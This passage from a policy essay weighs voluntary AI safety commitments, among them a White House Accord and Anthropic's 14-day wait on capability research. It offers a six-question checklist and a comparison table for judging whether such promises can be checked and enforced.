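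The 2023 commitments are also evidence for the critics' view. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and more than three years later Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. Congress might have passed nothing even without the commitments, since it fails to pass laws for many reasons. But the commitments gave legislators an excuse to wait, and the companies had weakened some of their promises before any federal law replaced them.

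Defenders reply that voluntary schemes give legislators material for laws, as SB 53 drew on the companies' safety frameworks. The Accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. A law requiring audits would also need competent auditors and a standard for them to apply. Six large companies will now be looking for auditors at once, and Deutscher mentions that the start-up AIUC has already released a framework for AI safety audits.

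This reply is convincing only if the scheme leaves a public record, because legislators cannot copy procedures or learn from results they have not seen. In September 2026, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns on AI policy, and its allies asked Trump to publish the confidential voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. If the six companies publish their minimum standards in January and their auditors' findings later in the year, Congress will be able to use both in drafting legislation, but if they publish neither, the critics will have the stronger case.

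A voluntary scheme could also specify when a binding law should replace it. The signatories could have agreed, for example, to support such a law if any of them missed a deadline by more than 60 days. Each company would then have a reason to care whether the others complied, and delay would make legislation more likely rather than less.

### A checklist for judging a commitment

Anyone who has to judge a promise from a developer can ask six questions about it.

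1. Does it require a specific act? Two strangers reading the promise should agree on whether the company has kept it. If they would not, the wording is too vague.
2. Is there a date? The promise should say when the act must begin and when it must be finished.
3. Who decides whether the company has complied? The answer should be a named person or body, preferably one that gains nothing from a favourable answer.
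4. Can an outsider see the evidence? Access to a summary that the company has written is not enough.
5. What does a breach cost? The cost can be a fine, lost computing time or a manager's bonus, but the company should have accepted it in advance.
6. Does the company have to give notice before it changes the text? Without notice, it can avoid a breach by rewriting the promise.

The table applies the questions to the Accord, including its December deadlines, and to Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training.

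| Question | White House Accord | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific act | Yes for hiring an auditor; no for "robust" controls | Mostly, but "advances the frontier" needs a definition |
| Date | Yes for the first steps; none for finishing an audit | Yes: 14 days from the end of training |
| Named decider | A board committee in each company, which reviews only that company | None announced |
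| Outside access | An auditor whom the company chooses | Possible through METR, if its staff can read the records of who used the model |
| Cost of a breach | None, apart from embarrassment and the government's displeasure | None, apart from embarrassment |
| Notice before changes | None | None; Amodei calls the wait an experiment |

Anthropic's promise is narrower than the Accord but easier to check, and neither sets a fixed penalty for breaking it. A government could improve the Accord most by setting a date for the first published audit. Anthropic could improve its promise on its own by writing the 14 days into the safety framework it publishes under California law. The state could then fine the company for breaking the rule, and if the company changed the rule, it would have to disclose the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could also provide the missing advance notice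 by promising that no change would apply to a model already in training.
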